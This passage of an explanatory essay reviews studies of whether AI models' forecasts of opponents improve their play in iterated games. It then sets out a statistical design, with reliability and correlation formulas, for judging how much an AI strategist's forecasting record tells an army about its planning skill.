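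Better forecasts help a model that can use them. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek against computer opponents that also tried to predict the model's moves. The researchers had programmed the opponents, so they knew exactly what each one predicted. They tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. It chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when it used its own estimate of the opponent's prediction, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers gave it the actual prediction. Its average squared forecasting error also fell by about two-thirds.

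Supplying beliefs from other matches led to significantly worse choices than supplying the true ones, so the improvement depended on correct information. In a separate pilot, GPT-5.4 always chose the action that best fitted its own stated forecast. Its main weakness in this game was therefore forecasting, whereas the models Sobotka and colleagues studied mainly failed to act on what they knew. However, the 54 decisions came from recorded games, so GPT-5.4's choices could not change what the opponent did next.

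Xie and colleagues also report a small test in live play, in which a model trained to predict opponents' moves used a simple rule to turn its predictions into actions. Over 60 matches, its average payoff rose from −9.4 to +0.3. In another experiment, further training raised a model's average payoff as the seeker from −13.7 to −4.3, while its accuracy at predicting the opponent fell from 70% to 60%. That result comes from only six matches, but it suggests that a player can improve without getting better at predicting its opponent.

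*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) followed a model's beliefs and choices sentence by sentence as it reasoned. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model. It played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each game lasted 30 rounds against one of five kinds of opponent.

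| Opponent | How often the model identified it correctly | Average probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 26% | 87% |
| Cooperates until betrayed, then always defects | 21% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last move | 51% | 35% |

*Figures are for the end of the model's reasoning in each round.*

The model played better against most of these opponents in rounds when it had correctly identified them. But it also played well against the random opponent, which it usually misidentified, because it tended to defect when unsure and defecting happened to be the best move against random play.

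Against an opponent that copied the model's last move, the best action was to cooperate. The model gave cooperation a probability of 71% before reasoning but only 35% after, even though it identified the opponent slightly more often after reasoning. As betrayals accumulated on both sides, it increasingly mistook the opponent for one that always defects. A strategist that made this mistake could treat an adversary's retaliation as unprovoked aggression, attack in response and still correctly forecast the next round of fighting.

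Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied only one model, so their results link its beliefs with its choices from round to round. An army choosing among strategists instead needs to know whether the systems with the most accurate beliefs also plan best.

A system can also win with very inaccurate beliefs. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had language models play a form of chess in which each side secretly chooses which of its pieces is king. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being the hidden king, and only one of them was. The model could still win because capturing pieces is useful in chess anyway. Its opponent was a simple program that did not anticipate the model's beliefs, and a stronger one might have exploited its mistakes.

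The evidence supports a positive link between forecasting and planning skill, at least when there are few options and the forecaster acts on its own forecasts. It gives no reason to expect the link to be equally strong for every system. None of these studies measured both skills in enough strategists to estimate the validity correlation.

### A study that would measure the link

The evidence in robotics has a similar gap. According to *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), existing tests either score a machine's predictions without letting it act on them, or let it act without a matched comparison to a machine that makes no predictions. A study of AI strategists would have to score forecasting and planning in the same systems.

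An evaluator could begin with 30 AI systems from as many developers as possible. Thirty versions of one language model would provide much less evidence because they would share most of their strengths and weaknesses. Human superforecasters could take the same tests as a separate group.

The evaluator would then divide a large number of wargames into two sets. In the first set, every system would forecast what other players will do and which side will win. ForecastBench-Sim, the test built on a strategy game, could supply many of the forecasting questions. In the second set, each system would command one side, with the same starting positions and opponents as every other system. Some opponents should study the system's habits and adapt to them.

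Measuring forecasting and planning in separate games keeps any familiarity a system has with one scenario from raising both scores and making the link between the two skills look stronger than it is. It also prevents the system from improving its forecasting score by making its own predictions come true.

Each system needs many games because luck hides the link. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation across systems that reflects skill. If one game has a reliability of c, the average of k independent games has a reliability of

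kc / (1 + (k − 1)c).

If c is 0.1, each system must play 36 games to reach a reliability of 0.8, or 1,080 games for all 30 systems. With fewer games, the study would underestimate the correlation. For example, if the true correlation is 0.7 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for forecasting and 0.5 for planning, the study would typically find a correlation of 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.44.

Thirty systems are enough to show whether a strong link exists but not to measure it precisely. If the study found a correlation of 0.43, the 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.68. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.2 on either side would take 67 systems, and 0.1 would take about 260. Finding that many independent systems could be harder than running the games.

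The evaluator should also control for general capability, because a more capable model will probably both forecast and plan better. An army can already read general test scores, so it needs to know what the forecast record adds. If r is the correlation between forecasting and planning, and a and b are their correlations with general capability, the correlation that remains after controlling for capability is

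(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If r is 0.6 and a and b are both 0.7, the remaining correlation is only 0.22. With 30 systems, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.54, so the study could not rule out that forecasts add nothing. An evaluator would need about 130 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

A study with a wide range of systems may also overstate how useful forecasts are for choosing among finalists. An army would probably consider only strong systems, whose forecasting scores are closer together. If those scores vary half as much as in the study, and the relationship is otherwise the same, a correlation of 0.6 would fall to 0.35.

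The evaluator could give every system the same list of plans to choose from in half of the planning games and have each system devise its own in the other half. Comparing the two halves would show whether forecasting skill only helps systems choose plans or is also correlated with the ability to devise them.

The study could also test which forecasting scores best predict planning skill. Candidates include the ordinary Brier score, a score weighted toward a commander's decision thresholds, and a score for how well a system ranks plans by their chance of success. With several scores and only 30 systems, one score is likely to look good by luck, so the evaluator should choose a score using some systems and check it on others.

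Even a precise correlation would not show whether better forecasts cause better plans. To test that, the evaluator could randomly give the same planner accurate forecasts in some games and less accurate ones in others, as Xie and colleagues did on a small scale with beliefs.

Researchers could also train some systems specifically to improve their forecasting scores and then measure their planning again. If their forecasts improved but their plans did not, the original correlation between forecasting and planning skill would become unreliable once developers began competing on forecasts.

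### How many campaigns a forecast record is worth

An evaluator can use a validity correlation to convert a forecast record into an equivalent number of campaigns, assuming that a campaign's result is a combination of planning skill and luck.

Measure skill on a scale that gives it a variance of 1 across strategists, and let c be the reliability of a single campaign. The variance of luck in one campaign is then (1 − c)/c, because 1 / (1 + (1 − c)/c) = c. Averaging k independent campaigns divides that variance by k. The squared correlation between the average result and planning skill is therefore

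1 / (1 + (1 − c)/(kc)) = kc / (kc + 1 − c).

A forecast record long enough to measure forecasting skill perfectly has a squared correlation of r² with planning skill, where r is the validity correlation. The two records are equally informative when

kc / (kc + 1 − c) = r².

Solving for k gives the number of campaigns that the forecast record is worth:

k = r²(1 − c) / (c(1 − r²)).

Both inputs in the table below are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for AI strategists. To see what c means, suppose an average strategist wins half its campaigns. If true win rates typically differ from 50% by 10 percentage points, c is 0.1² / 0.25 = 0.04. Typical differences of about 16 points give a c of 0.1, and differences of about 27 points give a c of 0.3.

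| Assumed validity correlation | Chance that the better of two forecasters is also the better planner | Campaigns' worth if c = 0.04 | If c = 0.1 | If c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 8 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 43 | 16 | 4.1 |

*The second column assumes that both skills follow a bell curve.*

When c is low, luck makes each campaign weaker evidence of planning skill, so it takes more campaigns to provide as much evidence as a forecast record, even though the forecasts are no better. If the validity correlation between forecasting and planning skill is 0.5, the better forecaster is the worse planner in one out of three pairs of strategists.

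Even so, an army could gain a lot by choosing among several candidates. Suppose c is 0.1 and the army picks the best forecaster out of ten. If the validity correlation is 0.5, that strategist should win about 62% of campaigns of which an average one would win half. If the correlation is 0.8, the figure rises to about 69%.

A real forecast record is worth less than the table suggests because it contains luck too. If strategists' edges typically differ by 0.01, and the score difference on one question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the reliability of n independent forecasts is

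0.01² / (0.01² + 0.15²/n) = n / (n + 225).

The one-year test on the world's 65 active conflicts is equivalent to about 357 independent forecasts, which gives a reliability of 0.61. The evaluator should therefore replace r² with 0.61r². At c = 0.1, the one-year record is as informative as about 1.6 campaigns if the validity correlation r is 0.5, and about 5.8 if it is 0.8. An army that fights one campaign a decade would need about 16 years to learn as much from its campaigns in the first case and 58 years in the second.

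More forecasting helps only up to a point. With a validity correlation of 0.5 and c at 0.1, no forecast record can be worth more than three campaigns as evidence, however many questions the strategist answers. To learn more, the army would need another kind of evidence, such as wargame results. If luck in the forecast record is unrelated to luck in the real campaigns, and both skills follow a bell curve, the evaluator can add the two records together. A forecast record worth three campaigns, combined with two real campaigns, is then worth five.

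The largest uncertainty is the validity correlation. If a study of 30 systems found a correlation of 0.43, the forecast record would provide as much evidence as two campaigns at c = 0.1, but the 95% interval would run from less than a tenth of a campaign to nearly eight campaigns. With 260 systems, the interval would narrow to between about one campaign and three and a half. The army would still have to assume that a correlation measured in wargames holds in real wars.
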